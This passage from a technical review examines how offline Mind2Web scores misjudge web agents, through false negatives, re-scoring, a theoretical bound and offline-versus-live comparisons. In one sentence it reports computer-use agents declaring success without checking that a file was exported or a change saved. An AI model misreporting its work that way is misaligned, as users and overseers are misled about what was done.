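| Reasonable action that differs from the recording | 39.2% | 31 | Yes, in the authors' judgement |
| Different filter, or filters in a different order | 11.4% | 9 | Yes, in the authors' judgement |
| Error of reasoning | 21.5% | 17 | No |
| Confusion between similar elements | 20.3% | 16 | Sometimes |
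| Suspected error in the label or screenshot | 7.6% | 6 | Unclear |

On this count, about half of the actions marked wrong (40 of 79) were valid. The true share could be higher, because some of the 16 choices of similar elements were also harmless, such as choosing the link beside the price checkbox. But this group also includes a page with several "booking" buttons that look identical in the shortened HTML the agent receives, and choosing the wrong one could book the wrong thing. If all 16 choices were valid, the share of false negatives would be 71%.

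The figure is uncertain, partly because the sample is small. With 40 cases out of 79, a standard 95% interval runs from about 40% to 62%, and it would be wider if the errors cluster within a few tasks. The authors sorted the cases themselves and do not report how often two people agreed. They also don't report carrying out the actions, and an action that looks reasonable on a saved page may not help complete the task. For example, the Nike brand page might have no way to filter by size.

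The share also cannot be used directly to correct the agent's score. When a model made the final choice of action, Gemini 1.5 Pro's final accuracy across all three splits was between 31% and 42%, depending on how Röder and colleagues presented the page. That accuracy would mean roughly 97 to 116 errors on 168 steps, so the 79 sorted errors may be only some of them, or they may come from an earlier stage of the agent.

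### Accepting steps in another order

Röder and colleagues also tried to repair part of the scoring by adding alternative valid actions to the 490 steps, which they found with a rule rather than annotators. If the target of one step also appears on the page at another step of the same task, the rule treats it as a possible substitute at that step. In a search for black shoes in size 10, for example, the size and colour filters are both on the page from the start, so the scorer can accept either one first.

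With these additions, scores rose by "up to 8.3%". The paper does not specify whether this means percentage points, which would take an agent from 40% to 48.3%, or a relative gain, which would take it from 40% to 43.3%.

Either way, the figure covers only one of the six causes. The rule detects only actions that the annotator also took at some point, so it misses cases where an agent used the search bar and the annotator never did. Such deviations belong to the largest group in the hand-sorted sample.

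The rule also needs a safeguard against rewarding pointless repetition. The location box is still on the page after the agent has entered the pick-up city, so a scorer could accept it again. Röder and colleagues write that they accept a substitute when the order doesn't affect the result, but they don't describe how they checked this.

### Re-scoring ScribeAgent

Shen and colleagues relaxed the element match and recovered more valid actions that had been marked wrong. They trained their agent, ScribeAgent, on recordings from users of Scribe, a program that turns browser actions into step-by-step guides. They did not train it on Mind2Web. ScribeAgent has a small version with 7 billion parameters and a large one with 32 billion.

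When they looked at the agent's failures, they often found that it had described the right action but named a different element. They then made three changes to the scoring:

1. They accepted the children and grandchildren of every accepted element.
2. They accepted any element with the same tag and the same text as the target, wherever it was on the page.
3. If the agent clicked on a text box, they replaced the click with a typing action before comparing it with the reference.

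The table shows the scores before and after these changes, when the agent had to name its target directly from the page's HTML.

| Version | Split | Element accuracy | Step success rate | Offline task success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Cross-Task | 28.6% → 48.8% | 26.8% → 48.3% | 0% → 5.5% |
| Small | Cross-Website | 27.6% → 58.0% | 25.6% → 56.7% | 0% → 6.8% |
| Small | Cross-Domain | 32.0% → 52.9% | 29.9% → 52.4% | 0% → 6.5% |
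| Large | Cross-Task | 38.0% → 58.0% | 35.6% → 52.0% | 0% → 5.7% |
| Large | Cross-Website | 34.1% → 67.3% | 32.5% → 59.8% | 0% → 11.8% |
| Large | Cross-Domain | 39.4% → 62.0% | 37.3% → 52.9% | 0% → 10.8% |

Shen and colleagues summarise the effect as an average increase of 8% in task success and element accuracy. This has to mean percentage points, because every task success rate in the table started at zero and a relative increase from zero is undefined. The figure may be the average of the six gains in task success, which is 7.9 points, or the average over both metrics and both of the settings they tested, which is 8.2 points. Either way, it understates how much the element match mattered here, since element accuracy rose by 20 to 33 points.

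The relaxed scoring made almost no difference in the other setting, where Shen and colleagues went down the list of candidates from MindAct's ranking model and replaced the agent's element with the first candidate that contained it. If the agent chose the text inside a button, this step already changed its choice to the button. Also accepting children and grandchildren raised element accuracy by at most 0.6 points and didn't change task success. Shen and colleagues did not use the tag-and-text match in this setting.

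The need to accept descendants is a little surprising, because the rule that Deng and colleagues describe should already cover most of them. Shen and colleagues report, however, that the data label only the outermost elements as correct. Deng's team may have removed some descendants when it filtered out elements that carried little meaning, but neither paper confirms this. Anyone who computes the metric should check the accepted elements in the data rather than rely on the description of the rule.

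The re-scored figures are probably somewhat too high. On the page of search results, every truck has a "Reserve" button with the same tag and text, so under the second change, an agent that reserved the most expensive truck would get credit for choosing the right element. The same would happen with Röder and colleagues' identical "booking" buttons. Shen and colleagues do not report the three changes separately, or how many of the newly accepted predictions would have worked on the website. The right figures should lie between the original scores, which are too strict, and the new ones.

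### Counting the valid actions on a screen

Another approach is to count the valid actions on each screen instead of starting from the agent's errors. Im and colleagues did this for phone apps, using tasks and recordings from four existing datasets. Two models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed actions for each screen. Annotators removed the wrong ones and added any that were missing. Three annotators then checked each step independently, and a majority vote decided which actions to keep. None of the project's 27 annotators were experts.

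The result covers 508 tasks in 66 apps, with 4,173 screenshots and 12,339 valid actions. Each step has an average of 2.95 valid actions, and this average ranges from 2.38 to 3.38 depending on the source dataset.

Two choices probably pushed this number up. Im and colleagues deliberately included tasks that a user can complete in several ways, for example through different menus. They also told the models to list both typing into a search field and clicking on it whenever typing would help, so one intention counts as two actions. But annotators may have overlooked valid actions that neither model proposed, and the majority vote would tend to remove unusual ones.

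The number also describes phone apps, and none of these studies includes a similar count for Mind2Web. Im and colleagues found that screens with more elements tend to offer more valid actions, which suggests that a crowded web page would offer more than a phone screen. Their screens average 36.5 elements. A Mind2Web page has far more, though users couldn't click most of them.

### Testing the 66% claim

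Im and colleagues conclude from the average of 2.95 valid actions per step that the single-path datasets they started from have "up to a 66% chance" of wrongly penalising a valid action. This figure, 1 − 1/2.95 ≈ 0.66, is the chance that an agent misses the reference action if it always picks a valid action and is equally likely to pick any of them.

Even for such an agent, an average of 66% is too high, because the number of valid actions varies from step to step. Suppose half the steps have one valid action and the other half have five. The average is three, so the formula gives 67%. But the agent never misses on the first half and misses 80% of the time on the second, so the real rate is 40%. The formula is exact only if every step has the same number of valid actions, and otherwise it overstates the rate.

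Real agents also don't pick evenly. Annotators tend to take the obvious route, and a model trained on human text and behaviour will often find the same route obvious. Röder and colleagues' results offer a rough check. Their version of SeeAct divides the page into sections, and each section can put forward a candidate action. When a model had to choose among four candidates, it picked the reference action 56% of the time on average. An even choice would have given 25%. (Some of the four were presumably bad actions, so this doesn't measure the penalty for valid ones, but it does show a strong pull towards the recorded action.)

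Im and colleagues' own scores also suggest that the 66% penalty doesn't apply at every step. In its best configuration, GPT-4.1 completed 42.7% of the tasks when any annotated valid action counted, and 27.4% on single-path data. If both scores cover the same tasks, about 64% of the completed tasks contained only reference actions. If each valid action had a 66% chance of being marked wrong, only about 4% of completed three-step tasks would still count (0.34³), and even fewer of the longer ones. A chance of about 10% per step would explain the 64% if the completed tasks had four steps each, or about 5% if they had eight. These estimates treat the steps as independent, which they aren't quite, but the gap between 4% and 64% is far too large for that to explain.

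For some agents the penalty could also be higher than 66%. If a dataset's annotators always used the menus, an agent that always uses the search bar would be marked wrong whenever either would work. The penalty depends on how closely the agent's habits match the annotators', and counting the valid actions on a screen doesn't measure that.

### Whether the ranking survives

Most people use these scores to compare two agents, and single-path scoring is reasonably defensible for that purpose. If every agent had the same share of its valid actions marked wrong, all the scores would be too low but the ranking would be correct. The rule for equivalent elements also prevents many of these errors within a single page. The gain of at most 0.6 points in ScribeAgent's second setting supports this, at least for nested elements and for agents that choose from a list of candidates.

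Marking valid actions wrong can lower one agent's score more than another's, which can reverse their ranking. Suppose one agent chooses a valid action on 80 of 100 steps, and 60% of those actions match the recording. Another chooses a valid action on only 60 steps, but 90% of those match. The first agent scores 48% and the second 54%, even though the first chose more valid actions.

An agent can gain this kind of advantage through training. Mind2Web's training and test demonstrations come from the same pool of crowd workers, who all had at least 1,000 approved jobs on the platform, studied the same training document and video, and passed the same qualification test. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that these workers may be more skilled at using the web than most people. The reviewers then applied the same conventions to every recording. A model fine-tuned on the training split learns how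 to operate websites, but it also learns that these annotators type without clicking first, leave advertisements alone and end a search task at the list of results. It may also learn subtler habits, such as whether they prefer the search bar or the menus.

A general model that sees only a few examples in its prompt has much less chance to learn the annotators' habits. Deng and colleagues compared GPT-4, prompted this way, with fine-tuned Flan-T5 models, and they call the comparison unfair. Some of Flan-T5's lead surely reflects skill gained from fine-tuning, since Flan-T5-XL couldn't do the task at all without it. We can't tell from the published scores how much of the rest comes from matching the annotators' habits.

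ScribeAgent's results suggest roughly how much an agent gains from training on the websites it is tested on. Using MindAct's ranked candidates, the large version of ScribeAgent has a step success rate of about 51% on all three splits. MindAct with Flan-T5-XL matches it on Cross-Task, where MindAct has trained on the same websites, but is about 12 points behind on the other two. MindAct's gain on familiar websites comes partly from useful knowledge of how they work, but may also come from knowing which routes the annotators usually took. A step score gives equal credit for both kinds of knowledge.

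When the two ScribeAgent versions named their targets directly, re-scoring kept them in the same order, which supports the defence, but it changed the gap between them. On Cross-Domain, the large version's lead in step success shrank from 7.4 points to 0.5, even though its lead in element accuracy grew slightly. A reader deciding whether the larger model is worth its extra cost could reach opposite conclusions from the two sets of scores.

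The offline task success rate appears to be even more sensitive to such differences. HTML-T5-XL, an agent fine-tuned on Mind2Web's training split, has a step success rate of 48.3% on Cross-Domain and completes 5.1% of the tasks. The large ScribeAgent, choosing from the ranked candidates, gets more steps right (51.2%) but completes no tasks. Shen and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between their training data and Mind2Web. The habit of clicking before typing can't be the whole explanation, because ScribeAgent's step success rate is only two points below its element accuracy, so few steps had the right element but the wrong operation. When they relaxed the match in the direct setting, the same model's task success rate on Cross-Domain rose from 0% to 10.8%. They did not re-score HTML-T5-XL, so it is unknown which model would score higher under the same rules.

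## Why step scores do not convert into task success

ScribeAgent got 51.2% of its steps right on Cross-Domain but completed no tasks. We should expect an agent with a middling step score to have a very low task score. The simplest conversion between the two assumes that an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, so it gets all n steps of a task right with probability pⁿ.

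### Multiplying the steps

MindAct with Flan-T5-XL has a step success rate of 52.0% on Cross-Task, and the average Mind2Web task takes 7.3 actions. The formula gives 0.52^7.3 ≈ 0.0085, or about two completed tasks out of 252. Deng and colleagues reported an offline task success rate of 5.2%, which is 13 tasks. On the other two splits the formula is even further off:

| Split | Step success rate | Predicted task success | Reported task success | Tasks predicted | Tasks completed |
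|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Task | 52.0% | 0.8% | 5.2% | 2 of 252 | 13 |
| Cross-Website | 38.9% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.2 of 177 | 9 |
| Cross-Domain | 39.6% | 0.1% | 2.9% | 1 of 912 | 26 |

The formula uses the same length for every task, but tasks differ in length. One sample task in the Mind2Web paper needs 14 actions, so others must be shorter than average. An agent that gets 52% of its steps right completes a seven-step task 1.0% of the time. If half the tasks have three steps and half have eleven, the average is still seven, but the agent completes 7.1% of them, nearly all of them three-step tasks.

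Differences in task difficulty have the same effect. Suppose every task has 7.3 steps, but the agent gets 73% of the steps right on half the tasks and 31% on the other half. Its step success rate is still 52%, yet it completes about 5% of the tasks, close to what Deng and colleagues reported. Either kind of variation could account for the gap, and the published averages don't show how much each contributes.

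Uneven difficulty within a task has the opposite effect, making task success lower than the average step score would suggest. Suppose each task has three steps that the agent gets right 90% of the time and a date picker that it gets right only 10% of the time. Its step success rate is 70%, which would give a task success rate of 24% if all four steps were equally hard. It completes only 7% of tasks because it fails at the date picker in 90% of them. MindAct's results suggest that the differences between tasks outweighed this effect. Those results can't come from one mistake leading to another, because offline mistakes don't carry over to later steps.

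Still, as the formula predicts, a small difference between agents in step accuracy becomes a proportionally larger difference in task success. *UItron* (2025), which presents a GUI agent of that name, reports this pattern in its offline tests and attributes it to the accumulation of steps. The gain in percentage points depends on the starting level. Over seven independent steps, going from 90% to 95% per step raises task success from 48% to 70%, while going from 50% to 55% raises it from 0.8% to 1.5%. Most Mind2Web scores are in the lower range, where a respectable improvement in step accuracy may add only one or two completed tasks.

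Live success can differ even more from the formula's result. The largest agent that Yang and colleagues trained gets 50.5% of steps right on their corrected Mind2Web data, so the formula gives a task success rate of 0.7% over 7.3 steps. The agent completed 19% or 37% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, depending on which model judged the runs. The two datasets contain different tasks, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

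### What changes when the agent acts for itself

Some of the differences between offline and live evaluation help the agent, and others hurt it:

| | Offline | Live | Effect on live success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid action other than the reference | Fails the step | Advances the task | Raises it |
| An invalid action | Fails the whole task | The agent may be able to undo it | Raises it |
| History | The annotator's actions | The agent's own, mistakes included | Lowers it |
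| Pages | The ones the annotator saw | Wherever the agent's actions lead | Lowers it |
| Effect of one error on the next step | None | Can make another error more likely | Lowers it |

**Recovery.** An agent that opens the wrong menu on a live website can close it and try again. *UItron* offers this room to explore and self-correct as an explanation for its live results. Some errors can't be undone, however. Going back from the wrong page takes one action, but cancelling a reservation for the wrong truck may be impossible.

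The agent also has to notice the error, which is hard for MindAct because it reads each page separately and its history lists only the actions, not how the page changed after them. A click that had no effect looks the same in the history as one that worked. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give a drop-down menu that appears after a click as an example of a useful cue.

*Don't Act Blindly* (2026) uses recorded phone tasks to roughly simulate recovery from errors. A correct action brings up the next recorded screen, and an incorrect one brings back the same screen. The agent may take up to twice as many steps as the demonstration. This setup can measure how often an agent follows an error with a correct action and how often it repeats the failed one. The simulation assumes that a wrong action changes nothing, which is reasonable for a tap on an empty part of the screen but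 not for a tap on the wrong link.

In offline tests, the history is a list of correct actions, so it shows the agent which parts of the task are done. In MindAct, it also affects which options the agent sees, because the ranking model's input includes the previous actions as well as the task description. A misleading entry could therefore push the target out of the top 50 before the larger model chooses. The published Recall@50 figures of 85 to 89% were measured with the annotator's history, and an agent working from its own may not reach them.

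The wording of the action history can also differ between offline tests and live runs. Mind2Web stores each past action as a symbolic record of the element and operation, which Yang and colleagues consider unrealistic. For their corrected version, they had a language model rewrite these records as ordinary descriptions. In live runs, their agents build the history themselves by writing a short description of each action as they go.

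A live agent can reach pages that no annotator recorded, such as an empty list of results, a form with an error message or a page covered by a pop-up. An agent trained only on clean demonstrations has seen no examples of how to recover from these situations.

**Compounding errors.** In the multiplication formula, each step has the same chance of failure. On a live website, a mistake can make the next one more likely by leaving the agent with an unfamiliar page and a misleading history. This matters mainly because it makes recovery less likely; if the first invalid action always failed the task, as it does offline, later errors would not matter. Valid actions can cause the same problem. For example, typing the date before the city also takes the agent to an unrecorded page, which it may handle less well.

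### A lower step score and a higher success rate

Consider two imaginary agents on a task with seven steps. Agent A usually does either what the annotator did or something wrong. Agent B often finds another valid way:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the reference action at each step | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Chance of another valid action | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Chance of an invalid action | 0.40 | 0.15 |
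| Step success rate | 50% | 40% |
| Offline task success rate | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Live success rate, without recovery | 2.8% | 32% |

A scores higher than B on both offline metrics. On a live website, any valid action counts, so A's chance of completing the task is 0.60⁷ and B's is 0.85⁷. B is about 1.4 times as likely as A to choose a valid action at any one step, which makes it about 11 times as likely to complete all seven. Zheng and colleagues found a reversal between offline and live scores among real agents in 2024.

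The 0.45 assumed for B is generous, since it means that three quarters of the actions marked wrong were valid. Röder and colleagues' hand-sorted sample suggests that the share is about half for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But B needs only a third of its mismatches to be valid to do as well as A, because it already has a 0.40 chance of taking the reference action and needs only a 0.20 chance of taking another valid one.

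The example also assumes that B does equally well on pages outside the recording, which it reaches more often than A. Suppose B chooses a valid action 85% of the time at the first step and less often after that, while A stays at 60% throughout. B still completes more tasks than A until its rate on later steps falls to about 57%. An agent that departs from the recording can therefore lose a lot of accuracy on unfamiliar pages and still do better on live tasks.

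Recovery can change the success rates even more than valid alternatives do. Suppose both agents can take up to 14 actions, an invalid action leaves the page unchanged, and each attempt is independent of the last. A then completes the task 85% of the time instead of 2.8%, and B almost always completes it. These figures are too optimistic, because an agent that chooses a wrong action is likely to choose it again when it sees the same page. Yang and colleagues run their agents at a temperature of zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the model's choices. Only the new entry in the history would then lead such an agent to choose a different action.

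A simulation that allows retries, like the one in *Don't Act Blindly*, might not correct the ranking. A recording contains only the screen that followed the annotator's action, so the simulation can't show where a different valid action would lead. If it counts such an action as incorrect, and attempts are again independent, A completes the task 60% of the time and B 31%. Both scores are higher than without retries, but A, the worse agent, still ranks first.

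### The GUI-Libra theorem

In *GUI-Libra*, Yang and colleagues combine several of these effects in one inequality. It gives a lower limit on an agent's live success rate, based partly on its offline score. The theorem uses the following quantities:

- s is a state, consisting of the task, the current page and the agent's history.
- π(a | s) is the probability that the agent π takes action a in state s.
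- V(s) is the set of valid actions in state s.
- a*(s) is the reference action in state s, which Yang and colleagues assume to be valid.
- H is the maximum number of steps in a live run.
- d_μ(s) is the share of recorded steps that have state s.
- dₜ(s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t of a live run.

(The paper writes A*(s) for the valid actions and ã(s) for the reference action. The star here marks the annotator's actions, as before.)

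Four further quantities follow from these:

- M_off is the average of π(a*(s) | s) over the recorded states. This is the step success rate.
- η is the average probability, again over the recorded states, that the agent takes an action in V(s) other than a*(s). These are the valid actions that earn no credit.
- C is the largest value of dₜ(s) / d_μ(s) over all steps t and all recorded states s. It measures how much more often the agent can be in some state during a live run than the recordings would suggest.
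- J is the probability that the agent completes the task within H steps. This is the live success rate.

The theorem states that

J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M_off − η)

The bracketed term is the average probability of an invalid action on the recorded pages. The theorem requires that every failed run contain at least one invalid action and that every state the agent can reach live also occur in the recordings.

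The proof is short:

1. By the first assumption, the chance of failure is at most the chance that the agent takes at least one invalid action.
2. That chance is at most the sum of the chances of an invalid action at each of the H steps.
3. The chance at any one step is an average over the states that the agent visits live. No state counts more than C times as much in this average as it does in the recordings, so the chance is at most C times the average over the recorded states.
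4. The average over the recorded states is 1 − M_off − η. Adding up H such terms gives the result.

To show how an offline score can mislead, Yang and colleagues give an example with a single state and three possible actions. For instance, the annotator may have clicked the search button, pressing Enter may work equally well, and the remaining action may be a click on an advertisement that ends the run in failure. They compare two agents:

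| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference action (M_off) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Other valid action (η) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Invalid action | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| True success (J) | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The offline score doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, while true success falls from 0.9 to 0.5. With only one step and one state, H and C are both 1, and the two sides of the inequality are equal. But this calculation requires η, which single-path scoring can't measure.

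Yang and colleagues also warn that training an agent to match the reference action may teach it to favour the annotator's choice over other valid ones. The agent may then lose alternatives that would have helped it recover on a live website. The example shows that the offline score could rise while this was happening, though not that it happens in practice.

### Putting numbers into the bound

Step validity, M_off + η, is the share of recorded steps at which the agent chooses a valid action. With H = 7 and C at its minimum of 1, the theorem's lower bound on the live success rate is positive only if step validity exceeds 6/7, or about 86%. Below that, the bound is negative, so it doesn't constrain the live success rate.

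| Step validity | Success with seven independent steps, no recovery | Lower limit, C = 1 | Lower limit, C = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (agent A) | 2.8% | None | None |
| 85% (agent B) | 32% | None | None |
| 90% | 48% | 30% | None |
| 95% | 70% | 65% | None |
| 99% | 93% | 93% | 51% |

The theorem therefore gives no information about either A or B, even though B succeeds 11 times as often. The same is probably true of real agents. If half the mismatches of Yang and colleagues' largest agent were valid, its 50.5% step success rate would correspond to a step validity of about 75%. Its live runs also allow more than seven steps, with limits of 15 on WebArena-Lite-v2 (locally hosted websites), 20 on the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, and 30 on Online-Mind2Web. Setting H to these limits raises the required step validity to 93%, 95% and 97% respectively, even with C = 1.

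In practice C cannot be 1 for tasks with several steps. Suppose the agent is the annotator and every task has seven steps. The state includes the history, so each recorded state belongs to one particular step. At step 3 of the truck task, the annotator is certain to be in the third recorded state, but that state makes up only one seventh of the task's recorded steps. The ratio of 1 to 1/7 is 7, so C equals H even for the annotator.

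Every run starts with an empty history, but only one in seven recorded steps has an empty history, so the first step alone makes the ratio at least 7 for any agent. At that ratio, the theorem guarantees nothing unless step validity is above 48/49, or about 98%.

This part of the problem comes from the definition of C, which compares the recordings with the agent's states at its worst single step. If we instead average the agent's states over the whole run, the annotator's ratio becomes 1, and the same proof works with this ratio in place of C. That brings the threshold back to 86% for an agent that visits the recorded states as often as the annotator did.

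Yang and colleagues also use the theorem to explain why it may help to limit how far an agent drifts during training. They give a second inequality for this:

C ≤ C_ref + H × √(2ε) / ρ

Here C_ref is the value of C for the agent before this training, ρ is the share of the rarest recorded state, and ε limits how much the two agents' choices can differ in each state, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A smaller ε gives a tighter limit on C, which makes sense because an agent that changes less will also visit more similar pages. The limit is less helpful in practice because it is loose even when ε is small. With ε = 0.001, the probability of any action can change by at most about two percentage points. Their corrected Cross-Task split has 1,328 steps, so if each state occurs once, ρ is 1/1,328. With H = 7, the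 inequality would still allow C to rise by more than 400.

### Whether the assumptions hold

The requirement that live states also occur in the recordings is harder to satisfy. Mind2Web has one demonstration per task, so as soon as the agent departs from the annotator's actions, its history contains an unrecorded action and its state is no longer in the dataset. Strictly, then, the requirement holds only for an agent that is certain to copy the annotator until the last step, and the theorem adds little in that case.

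Defining the state more loosely helps a little. If only the current page counts, an agent that presses Enter and one that clicks the search button may reach the same state, the results page. But the recordings still don't include a form with the date filled in and the city blank.

We could instead drop the assumption and subtract the probability L that the agent ever leaves the recorded states:

J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M_off − η) − L

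In a seven-step task, an agent stays within the recorded states only if it takes the reference action at each of the first six steps. Agent A does this 1.6% of the time and agent B 0.4%, so L is at least 98% for both. This version is valid without the assumption, but it guarantees nothing for agents like these.

The other assumption, that a failed run contains an invalid action, is more reasonable but has exceptions. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), a study of computer-use agents, describes runs in which agents carry out a plausible sequence of actions and declare success without checking that the file was exported or the change saved. The assumption can still hold for these runs if stopping counts as an action, because stopping too early is then invalid. But Mind2Web has no operation for stopping, so its step success rate can't measure how often an agent stops too early.

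A run can also fail because it reaches the step limit. On a long task, an agent that clicks each text box before typing could run out of steps without doing anything invalid. The website may also block the agent with a CAPTCHA. WebJudge's verdicts differ from human verdicts on about 15% of runs, so a reported failure may be a success.

The proof also relies on every reference action being valid. Yang and colleagues found errors in the action types or coordinates of roughly 20% of the steps in AndroidControl, a dataset of recorded phone tasks. When an agent repeats such an error, M_off counts it as a valid action, so the calculated lower limit is too high.

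Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem gives only a lower limit on task success. Suppose two agents both have a step validity of 90%, with H = 7 and C = 1. The theorem guarantees each a success rate of at least 30%. If their steps are independent and one agent never recovers from a mistake, it completes 48% of its tasks. If the other can retry freely, it would complete nearly all of them. Yang and colleagues write that the offline score "becomes predictive" of live success when C is bounded and η is small or similar across agents. Under those conditions, a higher offline score raises the guaranteed minimum, but the agent with the higher minimum can still have the lower success rate.

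The theorem explains why offline and live scores differ, but it doesn't predict by how much. Estimating η requires someone to judge the actions that didn't match the recording, and estimating C requires knowing which pages the agent visits in live runs. Anyone with enough live runs to estimate C can measure task success directly by counting the tasks the agent completed.

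## The 2024 SeeAct comparison of offline and live scores

According to Xue and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues were the first to run Mind2Web tasks on live websites and have people judge the results. Zheng and colleagues tested four agents both offline and live, and the offline scores ranked some of them in the wrong order.

The models are long out of date. SeeAct, the paper's agent, runs on GPT-4V, a 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts images. In 2025, Xue and colleagues found that OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 did better than SeeAct on live tasks, though three other newer agents did not. Later models have outperformed both Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7. The experiment is still useful as a test of the metric, and it is small enough to check by hand.

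### Four agents on 90 tasks

Zheng and colleagues drew 30 tasks from each of the three Mind2Web test splits. The original annotators had needed one to four actions for 37 of the tasks, five to nine for 35, and ten to eighteen for the remaining 18. The four agents were:

- **Flan-T5-XL**, fine-tuned on the Mind2Web training demonstrations and running inside MindAct.
- **GPT-4**, also inside MindAct, prompted with three worked examples and given no images.
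- **SeeAct with textual choices.** After describing the next action from a screenshot, GPT-4V picks the matching element from MindAct's shortlist of 50, shown as text options.
- **SeeAct with human grounding.** GPT-4V describes the action, and a person finds the element it means. ("Grounding" is the usual term for matching a description to an element.) Nobody could deploy this as an automatic agent, but it shows how good GPT-4V's plans are when finding the element is not an obstacle.

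A human annotator monitored and judged each live run. The team reworded only time-sensitive tasks, for example by updating a flight date. If a website change had made a task impossible, they replaced it with another from the same split. They also closed pop-up advertisements by hand.

According to its documentation, the live-testing tool, *SeeAct*, pauses before every action by default. The annotator can then accept the action, reject it, or take over the browser and leave the agent a message. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often, if ever, annotators took over during the experiment.

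### The scores

Besides the usual offline task success rate, the paper gives a version that allows one mismatch per task. All the percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 90, shown here in brackets:

| Agent | Offline, no error allowed | Offline, one error allowed | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 4.4% (4) | 24.4% (22) | 8.9% (8) |
| GPT-4 | 1.1% (1) | 12.2% (11) | 13.3% (12) |
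| SeeAct, textual choices | 3.3% (3) | 12.2% (11) | 37.8% (34) |
| SeeAct, human grounding | 13.3% (12) | 27.8% (25) | 51.1% (46) |

The step success rates come partly from the full test splits and partly from 30 tasks per split:

| Agent | Tasks scored | Cross-Task | Cross-Website | Cross-Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | Full splits | 53.5% | 41.1% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4 | 30 per split | 32.3% | 27.0% | 29.7% |
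| SeeAct, textual choices | Full splits | 40.2% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| SeeAct, textual choices | 30 per split | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| SeeAct, human grounding | 30 per split | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

SeeAct with human grounding comes first on every measure. Among the three automatic agents, Flan-T5-XL scores highest offline. Its step success rate on the three full splits is 13, 9 and 2 points higher than SeeAct with textual choices. But on live websites it completed the fewest tasks, and SeeAct with textual choices completed more than four times as many.

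The paper's first version reported different figures, based on 50 live tasks. SeeAct with human grounding completed 50% of them, and Zheng and colleagues' project page still gives this headline result. GPT-4 completed ten tasks (20%) and Flan-T5 completed nine (18%). The later result covers 90 tasks, but Flan-T5 completed only eight of them, so some of the original tasks or runs must have changed.

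### Which differences are larger than chance

Zheng and colleagues point out that GPT-4 beat Flan-T5-XL by 4.4 percentage points live, despite a much lower offline step success rate. GPT-4 completed 12 live tasks and Flan-T5-XL completed eight.

If all the agents attempted the same live tasks, the fairest way to compare two of them is to look only at the tasks that one completed and the other did not. If the agents were equally good, each of these tasks would be a coin toss. The paper gives only totals, so we don't know how many such tasks there were. In the best case for GPT-4, it completed all eight of Flan-T5-XL's tasks and four more. The chance that equally good agents would split those four tasks so unevenly, in either direction, is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5%. Any other overlap between their completed tasks gives a higher chance. Researchers usually want 5% or less before they treat a difference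 as real, so GPT-4's lead doesn't qualify.

The same calculation for other pairs gives:

| Agents compared | Tasks completed | Lowest possible chance | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live: GPT-4 and Flan-T5-XL | 12 and 8 | 12.5% | 50% |
| Live: SeeAct (choices) and Flan-T5-XL | 34 and 8 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Live: SeeAct (choices) and GPT-4 | 34 and 12 | Under 0.01% | 0.2% |
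| Live: SeeAct (human grounding) and SeeAct (choices) | 46 and 34 | 0.05% | 22% |
| Offline, no error: Flan-T5-XL and GPT-4 | 4 and 1 | 25% | 38% |
| Offline, one error: Flan-T5-XL and SeeAct (choices) | 22 and 11 | 0.1% | 8% |

SeeAct's live lead over Flan-T5-XL has a 95% interval of about 17 to 41 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. When one error is allowed, Flan-T5-XL's offline lead over SeeAct is probably real too, although it would narrowly miss significance at the 5% level if the two agents had succeeded on entirely different tasks. With no error allowed, Flan-T5-XL leads by one task.

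These tests account only for chance in which tasks the team sampled. Live results also vary from run to run. When Pan and colleagues ran six models three times each on 104 live tasks, the standard deviation of the success rate was between 1.1 and 4.0 points. A gap of 4.4 points could easily shrink or change sign in a second run.

The comparison between GPT-4 and Flan-T5-XL is cleaner, but its result is unclear. Both models ran inside MindAct, with the same three operations and the same kind of multiple-choice question, so the main differences between them are the model and the fine-tuning. SeeAct also had screenshots and extra actions. The results do support the weaker claim that Flan-T5-XL's offline advantage over GPT-4 did not carry over to live websites. Flan-T5-XL was 11 tasks ahead offline, with one error allowed, and four behind live. That is a swing of 17 percentage points, with a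 95% interval from 2 to 31 if we treat the four totals as independent samples.

### A rank correlation from four agents

Kendall's rank correlation is a common measure of how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of agents that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in different orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

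The four agents form six pairs. The offline ranking with no error allowed agrees with the live ranking on four pairs and disagrees on two, both involving Flan-T5-XL, so the rank correlation is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Ranking the agents by average step success rate gives the same offline order and therefore the same correlation.

With only four agents, a correlation of 0.33 is weak evidence that the offline and live rankings agree. Nine of the 24 possible orders have a correlation of at least 0.33 with the live ranking, so a random order would do as well 37.5% of the time. Even perfect agreement would occur by chance one time in 24.

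The figure also depends on counting SeeAct with human grounding as an agent. It comes first in both rankings, so it adds three pairs that agree. Without it, only one of the three remaining pairs agrees, and the correlation becomes −0.33. Three agents provide even less evidence than four, so this result doesn't show that offline scores rank automatic agents backwards.

### Allowing one error

Allowing one mismatch per task brings the offline score close to live success for GPT-4, but not for SeeAct or Flan-T5-XL. Allowing a mismatch could compensate for a valid action that offline scoring marks wrong. Under this rule, GPT-4 is credited with 11 tasks offline, and it completed 12 live. SeeAct's offline count is only about a third of its live count with textual choices and about half with human grounding. Flan-T5-XL is credited with 22 tasks offline but completed only eight on live websites.

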